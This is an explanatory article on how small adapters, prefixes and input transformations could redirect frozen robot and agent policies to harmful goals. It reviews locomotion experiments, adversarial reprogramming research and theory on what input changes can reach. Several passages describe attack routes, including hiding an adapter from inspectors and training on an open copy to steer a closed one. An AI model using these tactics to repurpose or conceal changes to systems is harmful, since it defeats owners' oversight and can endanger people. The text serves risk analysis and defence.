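# How small adapters could turn pretrained control and agent policies to harmful ends, and what could prevent it

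## Pretrained policies, small adapters and who might misuse them

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A robot's policy might map camera images and joint angles to motor commands, while a trading system's policy maps market data to a decision to buy, sell or wait. A language model working as a software agent also has a policy, which maps text to commands for a browser or a computer. These policies are now usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If π is the policy and o is the observation, the action is a = π(o) or, if the policy is partly random, a draw from a probability distribution over the possible actions.

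Builders increasingly start with a policy network that somebody else has already trained on a large and varied body of data, and fit it to their own job with a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter may have a tiny fraction of the original network's parameters and may leave the original weights unchanged. This method suits a factory that wants a robot arm to insert bolts, but it might equally suit someone who wants the arm to injure a person. In *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, a paper on robot locomotion, Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025) warned that trained modules on a policy's input might turn the policy to harmful ends, though they did not test the idea.

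### Why policies come pretrained

The practice of adapting a general pretrained model comes from language technology. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes how the field moved from training a specialised system for each task to training one general model on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then adapting it, so that each new user needs much less labelled data. Roboticists adopted both the practice and the models. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs motor actions. According to *LAP* (2026), builders typically start from a vision-language model already trained on internet-scale data and train it further on recordings from many different robot bodies.

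A pretrained policy may be useless on a new robot until someone adapts it. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) tested π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on four assembly jobs with an industrial arm, including fitting a bolt into a hexagonal recess and pressing a bearing into its housing. Before adaptation, the model completed none of the steps. After full retraining on 200 human demonstrations per job, about five and a half hours of recordings in all, it completed 76 per cent of them on average. Full retraining adjusted 3,238 million parameters and needed 36.2 GiB of memory for the parameters and optimiser alone, so the team ran it on a data-centre processor. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices in place of most of the weights, reduced that memory to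 10.8 GiB, low enough for a consumer graphics card, and scored within two percentage points of full retraining.

The saving was limited because about 415 million of the 496 million parameters that the LoRA version still trained belonged to the vision part, which the team retrained in full. When they froze that part, the score dropped to 14 per cent. None of this work concerned misuse, but a graphics card and five hours of demonstrations would cost the same if the demonstrations showed a harmful task.

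Saving storage is another reason for builders to use adapters. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a hundred separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would take up about 35 terabytes. One copy plus a hundred LoRA files of 35 megabytes each would take up 354 gigabytes. Files that small are easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are available on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A builder may well get both the pretrained model and the adapter from strangers.

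### Four ways to adapt a policy

The baseline is full fine-tuning, in which training may move every weight. If θ stands for all the weights of the policy, the adapted policy uses

θ′ = θ + Δθ,

and Δθ has as many entries as θ. The builder must hold the weights, must have the memory to train them all, and ends up storing a complete second model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the general name for the cheaper alternatives, which train only a small number of parameters, either new ones or a selection of the model's own.

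LoRA works on the same weights as full fine-tuning but restricts the change. A neural network is largely a stack of matrices, and for a chosen matrix W with d rows and k columns LoRA uses

W′ = W + AB,

where A is d × r, B is r × k, and r, the rank, is small. Training leaves W alone and adjusts only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers where W holds dk. The builder stores A and B. Hu and colleagues point out that one can add the product AB into W before deployment, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and subtract it later to get W back. LoRA therefore counts as a change to the weights, even though its users often describe the base model as frozen: the computation runs on W′, and whoever applies it needs access to the weights.

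An input adapter leaves the whole network alone and rewrites what goes into it. The action becomes

a = π(h(o)),

where h is a small trained network and π is a frozen policy, one whose weights do not change during adaptation. In one version that Przystupa and colleagues tried, h(o) = o + H₂σ(H₁o), which is the original observation plus a learned correction; H₁ and H₂ are trained matrices, and σ replaces negative values with zero. The builder stores only h. Running it takes no view inside the policy, just a place between the sensors and the network, which for the owner of a robot is ordinary software.

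A prefix also works through the input, by adding to it. Many current policies are transformers, networks that process a sequence of vectors in which each vector can influence how the network handles the others. The policy then computes

a = π([w₁, …, wₘ; o]),

where the w's are trained vectors that stay the same for every observation and need not correspond to any word or sensor reading. The builder stores m vectors. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced the method for language models and placed trained vectors at every layer of the network, not only at its input. On turning data tables into text they matched full fine-tuning while training about 0.1 per cent as many parameters; on summarising news articles they fell somewhat short of it. Since the model itself never changes, a single copy can serve many users at once, each with a private prefix.

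"Soft prompt" is the wider term for trained vectors at any position in the input sequence. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, distinguishes vectors placed before the input from trainable vectors placed among the embedded words (words converted into vectors). A prefix at the input layer is one kind of soft prompt, while a prefix at deeper layers requires access to the network's internals. Robot builders already use soft prompts for harmless purposes. *LAP* cites X-VLA, a system with a separate soft prompt for each robot body.

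| Method | Formula | What the builder stores | Access needed to run it | Do the base weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | θ′ = θ + Δθ | A complete new model | The weights | Yes |
| LoRA | W′ = W + AB | A and B | The weights | Yes, in effect |
| Input adapter | a = π(h(o)) | The small network h | The observations on their way in | No |
| Prefix | a = π([w₁, …, wₘ; o]) | m vectors, or m per layer | The embedded input, and inner layers for deeper prefixes | No |

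Training a small module usually takes more access to the model than running it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how each trainable number affects the error. For a soft prompt, that calculation has to pass backwards through every frozen layer, as *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) explains. So the trainer needs a copy of the model's weights, or a service that does the calculation, even if the module never changes those weights. A closed service that accepts only text can't be used with a soft prompt.

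Withholding a policy's weights does not always prevent others from adapting it, though. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) adapted robot policies using only their inputs and outputs. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. They trained a small network to choose that noise by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error toward a numerical reward. In some cases, success rose from 20 to 90 per cent in fewer than 50 attempts. They suggest that builders could adapt proprietary models this way through an API, a remote interface to a model on someone else's servers. The method is closely related to the input adapter, but it changes the noise rather than the observation. A provider could block it by drawing the noise on its own servers, but could not block input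 adapters in the same way, because the customer has to supply the observations.

### How small the files are

Sixteen prefix vectors of width 2,048 contain 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 65,536 bytes, or about 64 KB, which is less than most photographs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes a soft prompt for π0.5, the successor to π0, that has this many numbers on the vision-and-language side and another 16 × 1,024 in the module that generates motor commands.

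A LoRA is small compared with the whole model but much larger than the prefix. The same paper compares its prefix with a rank-16 LoRA on the vision-and-language side, which has 19.6 million parameters, some 600 times as many, and takes up about 39 MB at the same precision. Including the motor module raises the LoRA's total to 26.5 million. Rank 16 is an ordinary choice, and *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) uses it for the same part of π0.5. The LoRA is so much larger because a rank-16 update to just one square matrix of width 2,048 takes 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536 numbers, twice as many as the prefix, and LoRA usually covers many matrices. The full π0, at 3,238 million parameters, would take up about 6.5 GB, nearly 100,000 times as much as the prefix.

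In *VLAFlow* (2026), enlarging a LoRA on the motor module from 13.0 million to 103.8 million parameters raised success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 63.2 to 78.6 per cent. But parameter count is a poor guide to how far an input adapter or prefix can change a policy's behaviour, since that also depends on what the frozen network can do.

### Who might misuse an adapter

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Adapters are an obvious candidate because training fits h, or A and B, or the prefix vectors, to whatever demonstrations or reward the trainer supplies, regardless of purpose.

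The most direct concern is a harmful deployer, someone who holds or rents a policy and adapts it for harm. A deployer with a private copy controls the weights, the inputs, the training data, the reward, and any safeguard that exists only as software on the same machine. A deployer who rents the policy through a remote service controls the inputs and whatever else the provider exposes. Neither has to hide the adapter from the policy's user, because the deployer is the user.

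A malicious supplier, by contrast, passes a harmful adapter to an unsuspecting user, for instance through a public site for sharing LoRA files. The supplier decides what is in the file and how to describe it, but loses control once somebody downloads it. The adapter has to do its advertised job well enough that people keep it, so the harm must stay hidden during normal use.

An outside attacker can alter part of what the policy observes for part of the time, for example by putting an object in front of a robot's camera or planting text on a web page that a software agent will read. This attacker does not run the policy and cannot install a module.

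Strictly speaking, the dual-use risk comes from the deployer, who uses the technique as its designers intended and changes only the goal. When the attacker is a supplier or an outsider, the person running the policy is a victim, or at least an unwilling instrument, and would gladly run a check that stopped the attack. Scanning downloaded adapters may therefore protect an honest robot builder, but a harmful deployer will skip the scan.

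Attack results for one of these actors apply only partly to the others. If a supplier's adapter produces harmful behaviour on a real policy, a deployer, who has nothing to conceal, could presumably produce the same behaviour more easily. But much of such an experiment measures concealment, which a deployer doesn't need. Attacks from outside provide evidence about whether a frozen policy can be controlled through its input alone. A deployer has fuller control of the input and might also achieve whatever these attacks achieve. An outside attack may fail because the attacker could change only a corner of the camera image, a limit that a deployer doesn't face.

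### Redirecting a policy and making it fail

An attacker can succeed either by disrupting a policy, so that it fails at its task, or by redirecting it, so that it competently pursues a goal the attacker chose. For example, a disrupted robot arm might drop a cup, while a redirected one might carry the cup to a spot the attacker picked. Redirection is much harder because the policy has to stay skilled after the change.

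*LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects through the same input, though the work has no hostile purpose. It also keeps robot policies frozen and alters the noise from which they generate actions. Scaling the noise up or down eventually made every policy fail. Cosmos3-Edge failed once the noise strayed more than 5 per cent from its usual size, while DreamZero-14B still worked with noise at a tenth of the usual size. Scaling the noise takes no training, but it doesn't steer the policy toward a goal. Training a small network to choose the noise instead raised success by an average of 26.2 percentage points across ten pairings of model and task. The improvement came from training toward a reward, which in these experiments was for doing the assigned task. A harmful reward would presumably work as well, but the experiments didn't test one, and the training could fail if the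 frozen policy cannot produce the harmful actions under any noise.

An outside attacker may be satisfied with disruption, such as stopping a warehouse for a day. A deployer usually gains nothing from making a robot fail, because they could already do that by unplugging it. The exception is a machine whose failure itself causes damage, such as a heavy vehicle that swerves. In most other cases, a fall in a policy's success rate from 90 to 10 per cent is weak evidence of the harm a deployer could cause. It is more useful to compare how often the policy did the specific thing the attacker named in advance with how often it would have done so anyway.

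## The 2025 robot locomotion study that raised the warning

Przystupa and colleagues wanted to know how little of a pretrained policy a builder has to train before it runs well in a body it has never controlled. They were not trying to disrupt or redirect a policy. Their warning about misuse is a single paragraph at the end of the paper, and how seriously to take it depends on how relevant the experiments are to misuse.

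### One policy for many bodies

*MetaMorph* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the kind of policy that the study used. The policy controls simulated robots with a spherical head and cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. For each limb, it receives one vector that combines current readings, such as speed and joint angle, with fixed facts about the body, such as the limb's length and the range of its joint. The policy is a transformer, which accepts sequences of different lengths, so one network can control bodies with different numbers of limbs. When Gupta and colleagues withheld the fixed facts, training failed to produce a policy that could control a varied set of bodies.

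Przystupa and colleagues trained policies of this kind on 100 bodies for 10 million time steps, where one step is one observation and one action. They trained separately on three terrains: flat ground, randomly generated rough ground, and ground with box-shaped obstacles. They then adapted the policies to six new bodies, giving each adaptation method 5 million steps per body and terrain. They repeated each experiment five times, starting from a different pretrained policy each time. The policy and a second network that helps train it had at most about 3.5 million parameters combined, roughly a thousandth as many as π0.

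The input adapter was a small network with 256 hidden units. The team tried one version that added a correction to the observation (a residual connection) and another whose output replaced the observation.

The team tested more varieties of prefix, changing the number of trained vectors, the layer at which the vectors joined the sequence, and their starting values. The starting values were zeros, small random numbers or the product of extra pretraining, in which the team went through the 100 training bodies again with the policy frozen, so that only the prefix changed. At MetaMorph's standard width of 128, a prefix of 50 vectors contains 6,400 numbers, less than 0.2 per cent of 3.5 million. The team believe that nobody had successfully trained a policy's prefix by reinforcement learning before.

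For comparison, they also tried several changes to the weights. They used LoRA and directly tuned parts of the network, including the embedding (the first matrix, which converts each limb's observation into the network's internal format) and the decoder (the last part, which produces the motor commands). They also tuned every weight and, separately, trained new policies from random weights.

### What training the input achieved

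An input adapter raised the average reward by 50 to 57 per cent, depending on the terrain, without changing the policy's weights. The table averages the paper's scores over the six bodies. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| What the team trained | Where the change lies | Flat | Rough | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained policy as it was) | None | 2,416 | 1,267 | 1,512 |
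| Input adapter | Input | 3,685 | 1,993 | 2,265 |
| Prefix | Input or deeper layers | 3,836 | 2,067 | 2,340 |
| Embedding only | Weights | 3,766 | 2,020 | 2,295 |
| Decoder only | Weights | 3,396 | 2,152 | 2,519 |
| LoRA | Weights | 4,143 | 2,353 | 2,605 |
| All weights | Weights | 4,432 | 2,574 | 2,969 |
| A new policy from scratch | New network | 3,535 | 1,573 | 2,137 |

These scores come from the best setting the team found for each method, which probably inflates the scores of methods with many settings to try, such as prefixes. The flat-ground score for LoRA may also be slightly off, because the paper lists identical scores for two different bodies.

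The gains varied widely among the six bodies. Two already ran well under the pretrained policy, and the input adapter raised their reward by only 12 to 19 per cent, which was not statistically significant by the team's test. The other four improved significantly on every terrain. The pretrained policy could barely move the third body, but the adapter raised its reward on rough ground from 137 to 1,339, almost ten times as much, although the team had changed only what went into the policy. This result supports the warning most strongly, because it suggests that a frozen policy may be capable of far more than it normally shows. But a new policy trained from scratch for 5 million steps scored 1,407 on the same body and terrain, so ordinary training could match the result without the frozen policy.

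The input adapter's averages were within about 2 per cent of those from tuning the embedding, and some elementary algebra suggests why. The policy begins by multiplying each limb's observation o by the embedding matrix W. If the adapter were just another matrix H, the policy would compute

W(Ho) = (WH)o,

which is what it would compute if somebody had replaced W with WH. The real adapter is not a single matrix, so the match is only approximate. Still, for anyone who can edit the weights, an input adapter does much the same work as a change to the first layer. Przystupa and colleagues themselves suggest that input methods and tuning the embedding or decoder may be roughly equivalent at this size of network.

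An untrained prefix often made the policy worse at once, especially when its vectors entered at an early layer, and in some settings the policy never recovered. Even vectors of zeros can do this, because a transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the vectors in its sequence and the new ones take a share. LoRA avoids the problem because its added matrices multiply to zero at the start. The problem rarely shows up in language work, where researchers usually measure a prefix only after training. But a robot has to act while it learns, and the team note that a period of poor performance could damage the hardware. Prefixes from the extra round of pretraining did much better, most of all on the third body. So the study accidentally disrupted some policies through their input, but only in the weak sense of making them run badly.

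Training more parameters usually helped. Fine-tuning every weight beat the input adapter on all 18 pairings of body and terrain, and the adapter achieved between 52 and 63 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The team recommends training as many parameters as possible in most cases, and using the input adapter when the base model is difficult to fine-tune directly.

### The warning itself

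In their "Broader Impact Statement", Przystupa and colleagues warn that their work may reveal a way to attack control policies. They connect this risk with adversarial reprogramming, citing three papers. Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained model perform a task its owner did not intend by changing only its inputs and how its outputs are read. They found that input adapters can measurably affect a policy's performance without changing the base weights, and from this they hypothesise that the techniques could "re-purpose pre-trained policies for other tasks, potentially in adversarial ways".

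The study gives two examples: an investment agent that delays a purchase and a controller that adds extra torque. It calls such actions "benign adversarial action decisions", presumably because each one would look innocent on its own. It cautions that research on parameter-efficient fine-tuning should also consider the negative consequences of using input adapters and prefixes for control, but it proposes no safeguards.

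It isn't clear who the attacker is meant to be. Someone who runs an investment agent for their own money has no reason to delay their purchases. The example makes more sense if the attacker is a malicious supplier whose adapter slowly costs its users money, or a fund manager who wants to cheat clients. A deployer might add torque to make a robot hit harder, but a saboteur could equally add it to wear out somebody else's motors. So the two examples fit a supplier at least as well as a harmful deployer, even though the experiments are closer to the deployer's position, because the same people choose the reward, train the adapter and run the policy.

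### From a new body to a new goal

The study never gave a policy a new goal. The reward was always for running as fast as possible to the right, both in pretraining and in adaptation. This is visible in the mathematics. For each body c, the learning problem consists of

(Sᶜ, Aᶜ, pᶜ, r),

where Sᶜ is the set of states the robot can be in, Aᶜ the set of actions it can take, and pᶜ the probabilities of moving from one state to another. All of these depend on the body. The reward r doesn't, and every adapter in the study learned to collect more of it. The result is therefore that a change of input can make a policy better at what its makers wanted. The warning concerns a policy that does something its makers did not want, and the paper infers that possibility without showing it.

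This step looks small for some goals, such as those that need only the old skill in a new direction. Suppose somebody wanted the robot to run north instead of east on flat ground. An adapter could rotate the directions in the observations by a quarter turn before passing them to the policy. The policy would correct its course exactly as before, but relative to the rotated directions. Since the physics is the same in every direction, the robot should run north just as well as it used to run east. Nobody in the study tried this, but it is hard to see why it would fail.

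Other goals need skills that the policy may not have. In *MetaMorph*, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of their policies for two new tasks, escaping from a bowl-shaped terrain and getting past cylindrical obstacles instead of boxes. This took only a third to a half of the training that new policies needed, but both tasks still consist of covering ground. *Knowledge Diversion for Efficient Morphology Control and Policy Transfer* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes existing policies of this family as general across bodies but tied to a single task, so that builders have to retrain for each new one. Feng, Shi and colleagues had a motive to stress this weakness because they were promoting a rival design, and the two tasks in *MetaMorph* show that "tied to a single task" is slightly too strong. Even so, they handled tasks such as pushing and manipulating a box by organising and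 training the weights differently. If new goals are this awkward to reach by changing the weights, they will probably be harder still to reach with a module that only edits the observations.

Experiments that steer a frozen policy by controlling its noise input suggest the same conclusion. Wagenmaker and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations used to train the policy and found that they could still steer it to complete the task, as long as it already showed some ability to do so. Their method selects among actions that the frozen policy is already likely to produce. An input adapter is less restricted because it can give the policy observations unlike any in its training data, but the policy may well respond with useless thrashing.

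The team could easily have tested their hypothesis with the torque example. MetaMorph's reward includes a small penalty for energy use, which favours small torques, so if the team kept that penalty, all their training pushed torque down. They could have used the same simulator to test whether an adapter could push torque up while the robot kept running, by changing the reward and measuring torque. The investment example is much further from the evidence, because the study contains no trading policy and its results on six simulated walkers don't show how a trading policy would respond to altered market data.

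### What an input adapter adds for someone who means harm

An attacker who controls the surrounding software needs no adapter for either example. A line or two of ordinary code after the policy can multiply every motor command by a constant or delay every purchase by a day. Machine learning becomes useful only when the harm requires skill, such as keeping the robot balanced while it does the wrong thing. Some evidence suggests that changing the policy's input then works better than modifying its output. When Wagenmaker and colleagues adapted π0 in simulation, steering its input noise raised success on one task from about 20 per cent to nearly 100, while two methods that modified or filtered the policy's actions afterwards brought no significant improvement.

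A harmful deployer who holds the weights has little reason to adapt only the input. Judging by the averages in this study, doing so would give up 17 to 24 per cent of the reward available from full fine-tuning. It would also save less effort than the parameter counts suggest, because every method received the same 5 million steps of practice and training still has to backpropagate through the whole frozen network. Adapting only the input does save memory for larger policies, but LoRA offers many of the same savings, as Ferchau and colleagues found with π0.

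Training a new policy was also a serious alternative, at least at this scale. New policies beat the input adapter on 7 of the 18 pairings, including four of the six bodies on flat ground. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, an earlier paper on the same family of simulated bodies, gives an idea of the compute required. It trained controllers from scratch on eight test tasks, some of which involved handling objects, with 5 million steps for each. When it evolved the bodies in simulation, it gave each controller the same number of steps and four processor cores. Even pretraining on 100 bodies takes little compute. Gupta and colleagues report 1.5 days on one graphics processor for 100 million steps, so by simple proportion the 10 million steps in this study would take less than four hours.

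So a wrongdoer would gain little by stealing the frozen policy in these experiments. Reusing a policy is more useful to them when its pretraining was too expensive to repeat, as with the large vision-language-action models. Experiments on 3.5-million-parameter networks can't establish whether input adapters are as effective on those models. Przystupa and colleagues name model scale as a crucial open question, particularly for prefixes, whose reported successes mostly involve far larger networks.

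An input adapter could make a real difference when outsiders can't access a policy's weights. Some policies run on a provider's servers or inside a sealed device that accepts observations and returns actions. Outsiders can't fine-tune that copy, but the customer still supplies the observations. Training the adapter by gradient descent requires the weights, but if the same policy is also available as an open download, the customer could train the adapter on the open copy and use it with the closed one.

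Otherwise the customer would have to learn from the policy's responses alone. Noise steering shows that this can work in principle. Wagenmaker and colleagues treated the frozen policy as part of the environment, like the floor or the robot's own weight, and after 80 practice runs they raised π0's success at turning on a toaster with a real arm from 5 attempts in 20 to 18. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) treats the policy the same way. Both methods control only the noise, though, and an observation with camera images is a much larger space to search. A provider would also receive every altered observation and could look for odd ones, which is impossible when the policy runs on the deployer's own machine.

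Ease of swapping matters mainly for concealment. An input adapter leaves the original weights file unchanged, so an inspector who compares that file with the published version will find no difference. Whoever runs the policy can remove the adapter before an inspection and put it back afterwards. A LoRA kept in a separate file has the same advantage until somebody merges it into the weights. This advantage hardly matters for networks as small as these, because the complete policy would take up only a few megabytes and a deployer could swap all of it.

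## Adversarial reprogramming and what a change of input can make a frozen model do

Przystupa and colleagues based their warning on adversarial reprogramming, a technique that researchers first demonstrated on image classifiers. An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list and doesn't control any physical movement, so it is very different from a robot policy. But the work on classifiers shows how much a change of input can alter what a model does while its weights stay fixed, and it includes some theory about when reprogramming fails.

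### Classifiers that count squares

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tried to make them count the white squares in a small picture. They placed the picture at the centre of a larger image and filled the border with a pattern of coloured pixels, which they called the adversarial program. Training adjusted only this pattern, which was the same for every picture. They chose in advance which ImageNet label would stand for each count, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

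If f is the frozen network and x is an input for the new task, the attacker computes

h_out(f(h_in(x))),

where h_in turns x into an image that f accepts and h_out translates the label that comes back. The attacker chooses h_in and h_out so that the result matches the new task.

Besides counting, the team tried classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on each task.

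| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6 to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0 to 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8 to 97.2% |
| Small colour photographs | 58.6 to 69.1% |
| Handwritten digits, networks with random weights | 10.3 to 93.3% |

The shuffled digits look like noise to a person, so a resemblance between digits and photographs can't explain the networks' success. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds deceptive images to the training data, made almost no difference to the one network the team tested it on. That defence prepares a network for small changes to familiar images, whereas an adversarial program can be as large and strange as the attacker likes.

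None of these tasks is harmful. The experiments showed that an outsider could make a model do work its owner did not intend. Elsayed and colleagues inferred that an attacker could steal computing time, make a photo service solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts, or run tasks that the provider's ethical rules forbid. The attacker they imagined is closest to a harmful deployer who rents a model, although in the experiments the attacker could also read the model's weights.

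### Text, queries and a change of name

An attacker can reprogram a network without reading its weights. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, repurposed networks that sorted surnames by language, questions by type, or film reviews by sentiment. Text made the problem harder because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. Their program replaced each word or letter of the new task with one from the classifier's vocabulary, chosen based on the original word or letter and its neighbours. They developed one version for an attacker who has the weights and another for an attacker who can only send text and see the returned label.

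In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) measured how much worse an attacker does at reprogramming an image classifier without access to its weights. They reprogrammed three ImageNet classifiers for two medical tasks, grading eye disease in retinal photographs and identifying types of skin lesion. With the largest training sets, an attacker who saw only the classifier's confidence scores reached about 80 per cent on both tasks, at most 1.4 percentage points below an attacker with full access. With less data, the gap grew to as much as 5.8 points.

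Researchers have also used adversarial reprogramming for legitimate tasks. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) lists uses that include classifying medical images, predicting the toxicity of molecules and classifying DNA sequences, some of them with networks trained only on photographs. The technique suits people with little data because it trains few parameters. It is now an ordinary way to reuse a frozen model, known as "model reprogramming", and it uses the same formula as the attack. The difference is whether the model's owner would approve of the new task, which can't be determined from the formula.

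### When reprogramming works

Similarity between the old task and the new one is a poor guide to whether reprogramming will work. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried 14 combinations of network, original task and new task in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. Networks trained on ImageNet, once reprogrammed, recognised handwritten Chinese digits with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. A small network trained on Chinese digits and reprogrammed for Arabic ones recognised only 19 per cent of them, although both tasks consist of reading digits.

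The explanation they propose starts from the fact that one pattern has to serve every image. For each image, the gradient gives the pixel changes that would push the network toward the wanted label. If different images call for opposite changes, no single pattern can satisfy them all. The team measured this agreement as

r = ‖average of the gradients‖₁ / average of ‖each gradient‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. When the images' gradients cancel out, r is 0, and it can rise to 1 when they don't. Across the 14 combinations, r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, but only when the team measured it after training the pattern.

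When measured before the attack, r did not predict how well reprogramming would work. The two networks with the highest values, both above 92 per cent, recognised only about a fifth of the digits after reprogramming. Englert and Lazić object that a correlation with r after the attack is unsurprising and hard to use for prediction. So an owner can't use r to certify a model as safe from reprogramming. Zheng and colleagues' broader finding is probably more useful. They found that reprogramming worked best on large models trained on large, varied data and given a simple new task. General-purpose robot policies are also large and trained on varied data, which is a reason to take the risk of reprogramming more seriously for them than for a small specialised controller.

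Reprogramming can work even on untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues had found that five of their six networks scored below 46 per cent on digits when their weights were random, which suggested that reprogramming draws on what a network has learned. Englert and Lazić suspected that the low scores came from layers, common in image networks, that rescale signals using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network, those averages are arbitrary placeholders. After Englert and Lazić set them by passing one batch of random images through each network, six untrained networks scored between 72.0 and 91.8 per cent on the same digits.

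They also proved two results about networks with two layers. If the weights are random and the network has no more hidden units than inputs, some program achieves accuracy arbitrarily close to 100 per cent on a family of simple two-class tasks, provided the input is large enough. The proof constructs a program that turns down the units whose random weights hinder the new task and leaves the helpful ones alone. But very long training on certain cleanly separated data leaves every unit either switched off or pointing in one of two directions. On many new tasks from the same family, no program then does better than guessing as the input grows. Training can therefore make a network harder to reprogram if it removes the variety among the network's units. Nobody would deliberately train a general-purpose policy this way, because it needs that variety to be useful.

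Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, look instead at the two functions that surround the frozen model. They separate reachability, meaning which of the model's labels the input transformation can bring about on the new data, from relabelling, meaning how the output mapping can translate the labels it receives. Take m examples of the new task, and let R(m) be the largest number of different label patterns that the input transformation can draw from the frozen model. Let L(m) be the largest number of ways the output mapping can translate any one of those patterns. The number of answer patterns that the whole construction can produce is then at most

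R(m) × L(m).

From this they derive a bound on the error from having too few examples. When both counts grow moderately with m, the number of examples needed depends on the sum of the two growth rates.

Some error remains however much data there is. Suppose a frozen classifier returns only "cat" or "dog" and somebody wants it to recognise ten equally common digits. The model can return only two answers, whatever the input transformation does, so relabelling can name at most two digits and accuracy can't exceed 20 per cent. Ye and colleagues describe this as a loss of information in the frozen model's labels, and add a second loss for cases where the output mapping is too limited to make the best use of those labels. Their theory covers only classifiers, but reachability, meaning which outputs a change of input can produce, is a useful idea for policies too.

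### What a prefix can and cannot express

A prefix is a more limited tool than a function that rewrites the whole input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what it does inside a transformer. An attention layer computes each position's output as a weighted average over all positions, and a prefix vector takes a share α of the total weight. Each original position then keeps (1 − α) times its former weight, so if a word received twice as much attention as its neighbour before, it still does. The output at that position changes from t to

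t′ = (1 − α)t + αv,

where v depends on the prefix but not on the input. The prefix therefore pulls every output toward the same fixed vector, and the input decides only how hard. Longer prefixes offer more directions in which to pull. In deeper layers the effects are richer, because a shift in one layer can alter what the next layer attends to, but changing the weights still allows more.

The team tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort digits into ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort them into descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but training only a prefix gave 0 per cent. Another had been trained on four tasks (sorting into ascending order, sorting into descending order, adding one and adding two) in equal proportion, with no indication of which one was wanted. A single prefix vector was enough to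 select any of the four, with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy.

With a prefix, a deeper network pretrained on the same four tasks could also combine two of them. It sorted digits and then added one to each with 93 per cent accuracy, though its pretraining had not included the combined task. But no prefix taught it to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurred, and accuracy on that task stayed at 1 per cent. A LoRA with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix reached 92 per cent on this task in a four-layer network, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can call up or combine skills from pretraining but may not teach a wholly new one.

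*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit for a network pretrained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new tasks, but could not make them optimal for sequences that each came from one of two coins. Such a predictor can only use the tosses it sees to narrow its estimate around a single bias, but the new task requires it to keep considering two separate biases. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning cannot make a one-layer transformer learn certain small datasets.

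These limits do not hold for every possible network. Petrov and colleagues hand-designed a transformer in which one trained vector determines the response to every input word, and they later proved that suitable weights would let a prefix approximate any function from sequences to sequences. Nothing in ordinary training favors such weights. However, the tests that show the limits used toy problems, and the team leaves open how far their findings apply to large models.

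They also conclude that if prompts and prefixes can't add new skills, a prompt that makes a language model misbehave must be drawing on an ability the model already had, which suggests that safety training had only hidden it. That limit on new skills is less reassuring for robots, because a robot arm needs no special skill to hurt someone. The motion that puts a tool down on a bench might also put it down on a hand.

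### From labels to actions

These papers studied classifiers and sequence models, so what follows for policies is an inference and not an experimental result. Consider a frozen policy π that has no memory and no randomness, so that each observation always leads to the same action. Suppose that an attacker wants it to follow a different policy π*, and can put any function h in front of it. Then some h achieves

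π(h(o)) = π*(o) for every observation o

exactly when each action that π* takes is one that π outputs for some input. If the condition holds, h can look up, for each o, an input that produces the required action. If it fails, there is an action that π never outputs, and nothing done to the input will produce it.

Reachability without relabelling means that some input must make the frozen policy output the actual commands the attacker wants. An attacker who reprograms a classifier can decide that "ostrich" means ten, but a motor carries out the command it receives. The condition matters for somebody who can alter only the observations, such as the customer of a sealed device. A deployer who also controls the software between the policy and the motors could avoid it by translating the commands.

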